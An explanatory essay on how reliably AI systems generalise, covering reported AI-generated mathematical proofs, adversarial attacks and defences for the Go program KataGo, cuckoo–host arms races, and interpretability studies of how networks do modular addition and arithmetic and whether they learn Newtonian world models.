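Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) settled it that November in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) and that they themselves had verified, simplified and clarified them. The practical gain is small because α was already so small, but the model had found something specialists had sought for decades.

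That month, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Anthropic models had also proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a central conjecture about prime numbers. Days later, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI on the same day released separate proofs of a conjecture, open since the 1970s, about the difficulty of algebraic calculations.

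These results rule out the strongest sceptical claim, that language models only retrieve and lightly adapt what they have read. A defender of direct fit could reply that a new proof combines familiar steps, so each step still lies close to known examples. But if interpolation can produce results like these, then calling what a model does interpolation gives little reason to expect it to fail on new problems.

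In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results from a single internal model. According to Aaronson's posts from that month, in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* (2026), the company had tried the model on about 4,000 open problems, so it solved roughly one in ten. That rate is remarkably high for problems on which whole communities had spent years, but it would be far too low for a system that has to be right every time, although everyday tasks are much easier.

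Mathematics also has an unusually good way to catch errors. Many of the new proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Even one mistake per 10,000 lines would leave 1,740 mistakes, but the checker rejects faulty lines and the model can then correct them. Not all of OpenAI's October results had been checked this way, and the company withdrew one, on the Hodge conjecture, because of a sign error.

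Suppose a system answers one question in ten correctly. A user with a perfect checker can discard the nine wrong answers, but a user without one can't tell which answer is right. Most uses of AI fall somewhere between these cases. A program can pass its tests and still fail later, and it may take years to learn that a medical recommendation was wrong.

The mathematical results also involve only one kind of novelty. The problems were unsolved, but they were stated in precise, standard terms, and the models had practiced mathematics extensively in training. A change in how a hospital stains its slides may be less intellectually challenging, but some classifiers did no better than guessing after this kind of change.

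## Search for inputs that make it fail

An opponent who targets a system's weak points can find failures so rare that an ordinary test would almost never include one. Shift tests draw cases from new conditions without targeting those weak points.

If a system fails on one case in a million, a test of 10,000 random cases has a 99 per cent chance of finding no failure, and the average score is close to perfect. But someone who discovers a single failing case can present it repeatedly. The relevant measure against such a person is the worst-case loss over every distribution they could produce, including one containing only that case.

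To look for adversarial inputs, a tester starts with an input, tries changes to it, keeps those that bring the system closer to failing, and repeats. This is the same kind of search as selection or training, with the opposite goal. A tester who has the network's weights can calculate which changes to the input will raise the loss, but otherwise has to try many inputs and compare the outputs. If the search finds no failures, the system has withstood only that method and that much effort, and a better search may still find one.

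The first famous examples came from image classifiers. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network misclassify a picture it had got right. The most reliable remedy has been adversarial training, which adds such altered pictures to the training set. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reported a record accuracy of about 74 per cent under a standard set of attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures used in many shift tests. The same classifier got about 94 per cent of unaltered pictures right, so a decade of work had reduced the gap to about 20 percentage points.

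### How a Go program learns from itself

The board game Go is a better test of whether great skill brings robustness. The best programs are far stronger than any person and train entirely against an opponent trying to win, and an attacker can only make legal moves.

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

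KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code, learned by self-play. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each next move and an estimate of who will win. Before moving, the program uses these numbers to explore possible continuations, and this search usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. Training then adjusts the network to bring its first suggestion closer to the move chosen by the search, and its estimate closer to the game's result. The improved network guides a better search in the next games, and the cycle repeats.

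KataGo's 2022 network played like one of Europe's top 100 players with no search. With 4,096 visits per move, meaning it examined roughly that many positions, it was much stronger than the best humans. An idealised form of self-play provably arrives at a strategy that no opponent can exploit, which gave some reason to hope that KataGo had come close to one.

### The ring of stones

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary network to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. The adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but the adversary learned only from its own moves, so it was trained to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. An untrained adversary would have lost every game against the full program. The team therefore started it against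 early versions of KataGo and, as it began to win, moved on to later versions and then gave KataGo more search.

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. The researchers then added a rule to KataGo that forbade such passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. A new adversary trained against the patched program found a quite different weakness.

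In this second attack, the adversary places a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds the group with a chain of its own that closes into a ring. Meanwhile the adversary surrounds the ring from outside, and can then capture it by filling the last empty points beside it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which even a novice can learn to do. Instead it plays elsewhere until it is too late and loses the whole ring, often dozens of stones, and the game. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

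The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs, whom KataGo would beat easily.

The same adversary, without retraining, won 6.1 per cent of its games against another superhuman program, Leela Zero, and 3.5 per cent against a third, ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, and a person could adapt better. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and used the strategy without a computer's help. The team's page *Human games* reports that he exploited a top-ranked KataGo bot in 14 of 15 games and won six of nine against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. He also beat the KataGo bot after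 giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks against several leading programs.

A directed search found the weakness in KataGo. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited it before, even though Go enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with the program since 2019.

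### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022 KataGo's developer began using hand-built positions with a ring attack under way to start a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08 per cent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against a May 2023 network that had received this training, and the adversary won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

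Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. In the first, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round they trained KataGo, with the latest adversary supplying 18 per cent of the training games, and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its evaluation from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large rings. The team trained a new program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. According to their page *Vision transformer*, it played just short of superhuman level at 32,768 visits.

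The table gives the adversary's win rate in per cent and its total training compute as a share of the compute used to train the network it attacked.

| Network attacked | Adversary | Training compute | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, 2022 | Original ring attack | 10 | – | 97 | – |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 13 | – | 65 | 27 |
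| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 6 | 91 | – | – |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 9 | – | 75 | 56 |
| Nine rounds of training | Last adversary of the series | 26 | – | 59 | 42 |
| Nine rounds of training | New ring attack | 5 | 81 | 4 | – |
| Transformer | Retrained ring attack | 467 | – | – | 78 |

More search helped in every case where the team varied it, but how much it helped depended on the attack. Sixteen times as many visits cut the win rate against the December 2023 network from 65 to 27 per cent. Against the May 2024 network, which had also trained on positions from the previous attacks, the same increase cut a new adversary's win rate only from 75 to 56 per cent.

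In the gift attack, which doesn't involve rings, KataGo gives the adversary two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating an earlier board position then prevents it from capturing one in return. This can revive an adversary group that was as good as dead. The rule almost never affects which move is best, so self-play does very little to train the network on the few positions where it does.

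After nine rounds, the network beat all the earlier adversaries in the series, though it seldom reached a perfect score even though they played weakly. To test it independently, Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary that had never played the networks from the earlier rounds. It also learned a ring attack, which worked very well at 512 visits but hardly at all at 4,096. The defence therefore helped against that attack, but it appears to have weakened the network's ordinary play. The original 2022 network beat the defended one in 66 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

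The transformer's adversary began as the original adversary and was then trained further. This additional training took less compute than training the transformer, but the total, including the original adversary's training, took more.

Pelrine's attempts show that the defences sometimes made attacks harder for humans. *Positional adversarial training*, another of the team's pages, reports that he needed more than 20 tries to copy the retrained ring attack at 512 visits, and that he managed the gift attack only against KataGo without real search. But he beat the same December 2023 network at 4,096 visits with a larger ring after only two failures.

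Tseng and colleagues propose a standard they call human robustness. A system meets it if a person of ordinary skill could not take over at any point and reliably do much better. None of their defended programs meets this standard, because an amateur shown the position can stop these attacks almost every time.

### Why the weakness survives

A likely explanation is that KataGo's usual style seldom produces rings, so self-play gives the network too few examples to learn when one is in danger. Hand-built positions add examples but cover only some of the combinations, because rings vary in size, the shape of the group inside, the number of empty points each side has left, and much else. A person who understands that the ring is about to run out of empty points can deal with all these variations. The networks apparently learn many of them separately, since a retrained adversary can win again by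 using variations that make little difference to a human defender.

The transformer's failure led Tseng and colleagues to suspect self-play, which the vulnerable programs had in common. But Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, later trained two networks without self-play, on a million games between strong human players. On positions from 24 of the original adversary's games, the attack succeeded against their convolutional network with a probability of 70 per cent. Human games presumably contain few such rings either, so the rarity of the positions seems to matter more than the source of the games.

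Their other network, which interleaved convolutional and transformer layers, reduced the probability to 24 per cent, so architecture seems to affect how well a network handles rings. But the games were recorded from an adversary trained against a different program, and KataGo's hand-built positions had also worked well against the original adversary. Training an adversary against the new network itself is a harder test.

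KataGo remains very strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one, but he had a two-stone head start and five hours for his moves, while KataGo had 20 seconds for each. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the deciding game as a quiet contest for territory, so we can learn little from that game about rings. The results for freshly trained adversaries cover only networks from 2024 and earlier, so they don't show whether further training has removed the weakness.

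### Cuckoos and their hosts

Some birds have long faced directed attacks on their decision rules. A female common cuckoo lays an egg in the nest of a smaller bird. Her chick usually hatches first, pushes the other eggs or chicks out, and takes all the food the hosts bring. Unlike an evolutionary trap, this deception improves under selection, because a cuckoo whose egg is accepted by the hosts leaves more offspring.

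Many cuckoo hosts have evolved to throw out eggs that look different from their own. In the mid-1980s, Michael Brooke, Nicholas Davies and their colleagues placed unlike model eggs in reed warbler nests at Wicken Fen in eastern England, and the warblers rejected them at about three-quarters of the nests. Real cuckoo eggs are harder for reed warblers to detect, because the cuckoos that use their nests lay eggs resembling the warblers' own. Dunnocks accept nearly everything, including a speckled cuckoo egg among their plain blue ones. The usual explanation is that cuckoos began to exploit dunnocks too recently for defences to have spread.

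A reed warbler that would reject a strange egg will still feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size. Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble found that the parents use the area of open mouths they see and the rate of begging calls they hear to decide how much food to bring. A cuckoo chick has only one mouth, but it compensates by calling about as fast as a whole brood of warblers.

The biologist Arnon Lotem explained why selection may not favour hosts that learn to recognise strange chicks. If parents learn what their young look like from their first brood, and a cuckoo chick has already removed their own young from the nest, they will learn the wrong chick and reject their own young in later years. Learning to recognise eggs is less risky because hosts normally see their own beside the cuckoo's.

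Still, some hosts do reject chicks. Naomi Langmore, Sarah Hunt and Kilner found that superb fairy-wrens in Australia abandoned about 40 per cent of the chicks of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, which specialises in fairy-wrens, and every chick of the shining bronze-cuckoo, which mostly uses other hosts. A defence that stops attackers adapted to other targets may stop fewer than half of the attackers adapted to overcome it. Similarly, the defended KataGo stopped the original adversary but not the retrained ones.

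### What repeated exposure buys

For a host, rejection also has a price, because it sometimes throws out its own egg. Take some invented numbers. A pair lays four eggs, and a cuckoo replaces one of them. If the pair accepts the cuckoo's egg, it raises no young. If it tries to reject, it succeeds 70 per cent of the time and then raises three, an average of 2.1. In a nest without a cuckoo, the same habit costs the pair an average of 0.3 of a chick. With q for the share of nests that cuckoos visit, rejection pays when

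2.1 × q > 0.3 × (1 − q),

that is, when q exceeds 12.5 per cent. With cuckoos in a fifth of nests the defence is worth having, and with cuckoos in one nest in twenty it does more harm than good.

The warblers at Wicken Fen changed in the direction this predicts. Between the mid-1980s and 1997, the share of nests with a cuckoo egg fell from roughly a fifth to a few per cent, and the share where warblers rejected model eggs fell from about three-quarters to a quarter. Brooke, Davies and Noble thought rejection had fallen too fast for genetic change alone to explain. Individual warblers probably adjust to the danger, since they reject eggs more readily after seeing a cuckoo at the nest.

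Exposure therefore gives hosts a defence that lasts while the attacks continue, but neither side necessarily reaches a point where the other can no longer improve. In Go, exposure gave KataGo near-immunity to known attacks and sometimes made new ones harder to develop. However, an adversary can practise against a frozen copy of the program for as long as the adversary's developers will pay for the computing. A cuckoo has to try one egg at a time on hosts that can respond, and its lineage improves over generations.

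Some hosts also make a successful attack hard to reuse. Among tawny-flanked prinias in Zambia, each female lays eggs of one colour and pattern, but these differ enormously between females, so an egg that passes in one nest will look wrong in many others. Go programs don't vary in this way in how they respond to rings, and Pelrine could learn the attack from games against one program and use it to beat another.

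## Find out which algorithm was learned

Behavioural tests, even hostile ones, cover only the inputs that somebody tried. A developer who has a network's weights can also try to work out how it computes its answers, and use that to predict what it will do with other inputs. Researchers call this mechanistic interpretability.

Researchers identify the algorithm a network learned largely by reading and changing its activations, the numbers that its internal units produce for a given input. To read them, researchers record the activations and fit a simple formula, called a probe, that recovers some quantity from them. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may never use it. To learn what the network uses, researchers set some units to zero or to their average value (ablation), or copy in the values those units had on a different input (activation patching).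 If the answer changes as expected, the network was relying on those units.

### A network that adds on a clock

Modular addition wraps round at a fixed number, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tasks like this. Some networks went from chance to perfect accuracy on new cases long after they had fitted their training examples. The researchers named this delayed generalisation grokking.

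Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. It added numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping back to 0 at 113, so there were 12,769 possible sums. They trained it on 30 per cent of these and tested it on the rest. Accuracy on the training sums quickly reached 100 per cent. Accuracy on the test sums stayed low at first, then rose to nearly 100 per cent after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

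The network places each number t at an angle w × t on a circle, with w = 2πk/P. Here P is the number at which the sums wrap and k is a whole number, the frequency. On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour takes up 30 degrees. To add 10 and 3, start with their angles, 300° and 90°. The cosine and sine of 300° are 0.5 and −0.866, and those of 90° are 0 and 1. The standard identities for adding angles then give

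cos(300° + 90°) = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866

sin(300° + 90°) = (−0.866) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

which are the cosine and sine of 30°, or one o'clock. The network then gives every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The right answer, 1, scores 1. Its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.866, and 7, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

With 113 numbers and k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which is too close to distinguish them reliably. The network used five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added their scores. If the five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

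Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation by interfering with the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing the other 95 per cent of frequencies slightly improved its performance. When they replaced its output scores with a weighted sum of five cosines, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The formula therefore describes the network well, and the little it leaves out seems to be mostly noise.

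Grokking is a gradual process, though it looks sudden if you track only test accuracy. During training, the researchers measured the loss with only the five frequencies left in, and again with only those five taken out. The trigonometric mechanism grew steadily while test accuracy was still poor. Accuracy jumped later, when weight decay, a penalty that keeps shrinking the weights, removed the memorised answers. By then the training loss was close to zero, so the penalty was the main thing still changing the weights. Without a penalty of this kind, the network did not grok.

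*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that grokking can be explained as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, where a circuit is a set of connected parts that does a particular job. Weight decay favours the circuit that produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. This theory predicted that a network could "ungrok", returning to memorised answers after further training on too few examples, and experiments confirmed it.

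### Another way to add

Networks do not always learn the clock method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two similar networks to add numbers that wrap around at 59. One had ordinary attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the input, and it learned the clock method. In the other, they held attention constant, which made it harder to multiply two inputs, and that network learned a different method, which they named the pizza.

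The pizza network also puts the numbers on circles, but it takes the midpoint between the two points instead of adding their angles. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by finding which line is nearest. Its scores have an extra factor:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The factor falls to zero when a and b are directly opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint on a single circle isn't enough to distinguish their sums, 8 and 10.

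The network avoids this problem by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. Two numbers that are 26 apart lie almost opposite each other on one circle, where the factor is 0.03. On two others the factors are 0.53 and 0.34, so the network can still identify the answer from those circles. When Zhong and colleagues left the network only one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and with three it got 91.4 per cent. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also finds that two-layer networks add by a kind of majority vote among their parts.

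A tester could not determine from accuracy alone which method a network uses, but someone who knew the formulas would test the pizza network on nearly opposite pairs first.

### One algorithm, spread thinly or thickly

The learning rule can also affect the result. A learning rule combines a method for working out how each neuron should change with an optimiser that turns this signal into new weights. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) compared many rules on sums that wrap at 31. With some rules, networks fitted every training sum but never grokked, and their accuracy on the other sums stayed near zero for 15,000 passes through the data. With every rule that did lead to grokking, networks learned the same trigonometric algorithm.

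These networks differed in how many neurons carried out the algorithm. The researchers measured the strength a of each neuron's outgoing connections and calculated

effective number of neurons = (sum of all a)² / (sum of all a²).

Two neurons of equal strength count as 2, while two with strengths 3 and 1 count as 16/10 = 1.6. The standard rule used about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. Changing the rule so that every neuron received an equally strong learning signal raised the number to 254.

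| | Standard rule | Equalised signal |
|---|---|---|
| Effective neurons, of 256 | 154 | 254 |
| Accuracy on held-out sums | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Neurons removed, most damaging first, before accuracy fell below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Share of neurons removed, weakest first, with accuracy still above 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Passes needed to learn subtraction afterwards | 640 | 1,540 |

The evenly spread network withstood damage better, but the concentrated one learned subtraction more than twice as fast, largely because it had nearly unused neurons. A new network needed 1,410 passes to learn subtraction, so earlier training on addition didn't help the evenly spread network. Both trained networks learned multiplication, which doesn't use the same circles, more slowly than a new one did. So even fully knowing the algorithm isn't enough to predict how a network will respond to damage or to a new task.

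### Arithmetic in language models

Language models pick up arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models on problems such as "226 − 68 =", which the models had to answer without writing out any working. To find which components mattered, they copied in activations from a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", one component at a time, and measured how much probability shifted from 158 to 38.

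Researchers found a circuit for arithmetic in Llama3-8B, the model they describe most fully. It kept 96 per cent of the model's performance when they replaced everything else with average values. In each of the later layers, the circuit needed only about 200 neurons, or 1.5 per cent of the layer. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to an even first number, or to results with a particular remainder. The researchers matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to patterns like these and called the collection a "bag of heuristics".

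Several rough rules can together pick out an exact answer. Suppose one neuron favours answers from 150 to 180, another those ending in 8, and a third those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two rules, and of these only 158 fits the third.

The researchers then switched off all neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy on problems that fitted that type's pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and accuracy on other problems fell less. Next, for each problem, they switched off the neurons whose patterns it matched. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons with unrelated patterns. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

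Pythia's heuristics developed gradually. The researchers found no earlier or later mechanism that competed with them, and no sign of the change from memorising to a general rule that occurs in grokking.

When Llama3-8B got a problem wrong, slightly more neurons matched the problem than when it got one right, but together they gave the right answer a little less support. The researchers had expected to find that too few heuristics applied to the problems it got wrong.

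### Circles again

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, although two of its three models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, were also in the earlier study. Kantamneni and Tegmark asked the models to add two numbers from 0 to 99. Each model represented a number by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle that repeats every 10, for example, 37 and 87 share a position because they have the same last digit. A line and a circle together make a helix.

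To test whether GPT-J used this helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced its internal state for a number with a version rebuilt from only the line and four circles. The rebuilt version raised the score of the right answer by 7.21 units, compared with 8.34 for the true state and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms. GPT-J's middle layers appear to combine the helices of the two numbers into a helix for their sum, which later layers use to produce the answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the models use the clock algorithm.

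However, the researchers could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, and they say the clock may be one of several methods the models use together. The models also got some sums wrong, which an exact clock would not do. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0 per cent right, GPT-J 80.5 per cent and Pythia 77.2 per cent.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Nikankin and colleagues would classify a neuron that responds to every answer ending in 8 as a last-digit heuristic. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe the same neuron as responding to one position on the circle on which numbers repeat every 10. They mainly describe how the model represents numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues describe what single neurons do with them.

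The clock and heuristics explanations still differ on whether the neurons together carry out one general procedure, and the evidence so far does not settle this. The clock explanation is missing the step that would prove it. The list of heuristics depends on patterns that people thought of in advance, and a neuron needed to match a pattern only about 60 per cent of the time to count.

### Symbols, words and code

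A model with one general procedure for arithmetic should use it however the problem is written. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested three Llama models on the same calculations written as symbols, word problems and Python code. They ranked the most influential neurons for each format and kept those that appeared in all three lists.

On addition and subtraction, the model performed nearly as well when the researchers kept these shared neurons and replaced the other neurons in the later layers with average values. Removing the shared neurons quickly destroyed its performance. For problems that Llama-3-8B solved in one format but not in another, they then copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 per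 cent of the failed multiplications. Copying the activations of the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures arise within one shared circuit, rather than because each format has its own. But the copied activations come from an attempt in which the model had already found the answer, so they may only transfer that answer. The experiment would then show that the three formats share the neurons that express an answer, but not that they share the calculation. Averaged over the four operations, only 30.6 per cent of the shared neurons matched exactly the same heuristics in all three formats.

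Sharing neurons also does not make the model robust to changes in format. In the same study, Llama-3-8B solved 75.4 per cent of multiplications written as symbols, 96.9 per cent of those written as code and 65.3 per cent of the word problems.

### Can many rough rules make a reliable algorithm?

Several rules that each only narrow down the answer can together determine it exactly, at least within a fixed range. For example, the remainders that a number leaves when divided by 7, 11 and 13 together identify any whole number from 0 to 1,000, because 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001. Each remainder alone fits dozens of numbers in that range. The three rules fail at 1,001, which leaves the same remainders as 0.

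A sum of heuristics is reliable only if the right answer gets more total support than any wrong answer on every input in the range. This depends on whether the heuristics fail on the same inputs. Suppose five heuristics each fail on 10 per cent of inputs and the majority decides. If their failures are independent, the majority is wrong on about 0.9 per cent of inputs, but if they all fail on the same inputs, it is wrong on 10 per cent. The pizza network does well because its circles are weak on different inputs.

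The heuristics in these language models overlap less well. All three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied were less accurate with larger numbers, which suggests that many of the heuristics become unreliable on the same sums. Sums with large numbers are probably rare in the text the models trained on. These models are also small by current standards and had to answer in a single step. Larger models can write out long addition or run a program, so their reliability at arithmetic need not depend on heuristics like these.

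### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

We know a right method for predicting the motion of planets, as we do for arithmetic. In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also governs falling objects and tides. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn something like Newton's law.

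The researchers simulated solar systems with one star and up to ten planets, using realistic orbits and stars of many different masses. Each training sequence listed the positions of the bodies at regular intervals of either a week or six months. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 narrow bands, and each token, the unit that a language model reads, stood for one band. The training set had 10 million sequences and 20 billion tokens. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next position.

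For solar systems outside its training data, the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. When it predicted a hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had stayed still.

The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is

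F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. After training on 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. They repeated the test with 10,000 simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted the network's predictions. They ran the search on five samples and got five different formulas:

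| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

In three of the five, the force does not depend on distance. When the researchers gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time, so neither the data nor the search program caused the errors.

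Vafa and colleagues describe the network as behaving as if it built a separate law for each sample. The formulas are weaker evidence for this than for the network's failure to learn Newton's law, because a search program has to return some formula. If the network's predictions follow no simple rule, the program will return a different odd formula for each sample.

### Same state, same answer

The force test is limited to one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. It checks whether a network has learned a given world model, meaning an internal representation of the states and rules that generate its data. The state is the information needed to work out what can happen next. For a planet, it consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that has learned the state should treat two inputs alike when they lead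 to the same state and be able to tell them apart when they lead to different states.

Take a counter on a line of numbered squares that starts on square 1, and four lists of moves:

- A: right (ends on square 2)
- B: right, right, left (ends on square 2)
- C: stay (ends on square 1)
- D: right, left (ends on square 1)

The researchers make up a task by assigning 0 or 1 to each square at random. They train a copy of the network on a few examples, look at its answers for lists of moves it wasn't trained on, and repeat this with many other tasks made the same way. The table gives invented answers from three networks on four such tasks, in the order A, B, C, D.

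| What the network relies on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Same square, same answer | Different square, different answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final square | 1100 | 0011 | 1111 | 0000 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 16 |
| Last move only | 1101 | 0111 | 1000 | 0010 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 16 |
| Nothing in the input | 1111 | 0000 | 1111 | 0000 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 16 |

The first network passes. The highest score to expect in the last column is one half, because two squares get the same random label half the time. The second network separates A from B, even though both end on square 2. The third treats equal states alike only because it treats all states alike, so the test needs both measures.

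For orbits, where the state varies continuously, the researchers used a version of this test that compares degrees of similarity. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state. It also failed when they trained it only on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which should have been easier.

### Kepler or Newton?

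Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the design of the network and its training. They made three changes, each of which built in a general assumption about the world without stating the law of gravity.

Liu and colleagues started with the 7,000 bands that represent each coordinate in Vafa and colleagues' network. Each band begins training as a separate symbol, so the network initially has no information that band 3,000 is next to band 3,001. When Liu and colleagues examined the released, trained network, the best simple readout of a coordinate recovered only 86 per cent of its variation. A network that cannot locate a planet precisely cannot compute the planet's distance from the star or the force between them. They therefore gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

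This caused small errors to build up as the network fed its own predictions back in, until simulated planets fell into the star or flew off into space. The researchers added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than networks that used bands.

The network still did not learn Newton's law until they limited how far back it could look. In Newton's mechanics, for short time steps,

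next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

and the acceleration comes from the force. Someone who sees only the last two positions therefore has to work out the force to predict the next one. Someone who sees a hundred positions can fit an ellipse through them and continue the curve.

The networks learned different things depending on which of the two kinds of input they received. The percentages below are the approximate share of the variation in each quantity that a linear probe could recover.

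| Positions the network could see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 100 | 90% | 99.8% |

The network that was given 100 positions learned something like Kepler's law, and it predicted orbits more accurately because a long record averages out noise. A developer who chose between the two networks by their accuracy on orbits would pick the one that fits an ellipse. Liu and colleagues expect the network that learned the force law to do better in radically new situations, but they did not test this.

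Liu and colleagues also used a simpler setup. All their stars had the same mass, whereas Vafa and colleagues used stars whose masses differed by up to a factor of ten. A planet's path bends more around a heavier star, and two positions are not enough to determine how much. A network limited to two positions could not have predicted those orbits, so the remedy would have to change for the original problem. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes, which show that the force is present inside the network. They did not test whether the network could use the force in a new task, as the earlier network had failed to do.

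The reply does show that the failure is not a general limit of transformers.

### What a partial explanation supports

Experiments with the board game Othello give mixed evidence about whether networks learn a world model. Earlier researchers trained networks to predict legal moves from lists of past moves, and found that a probe could recover the positions of the pieces from the activations. Vafa and colleagues trained similar networks, whose top-ranked moves were legal more than 99 per cent of the time, but these did poorly on the inductive bias probe. When one of these networks was trained further to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. It had apparently kept only the information about the board that it needed to predict legal moves.

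A network that scores poorly on the probe may still have learned something it can carry over to a new task. A transformer trained on Othello scored no better on the probe than an untrained one. But when both learned to judge which colour had more pieces on the board, the Othello-trained one was right 95.6 per cent of the time and the other 75.4 per cent.

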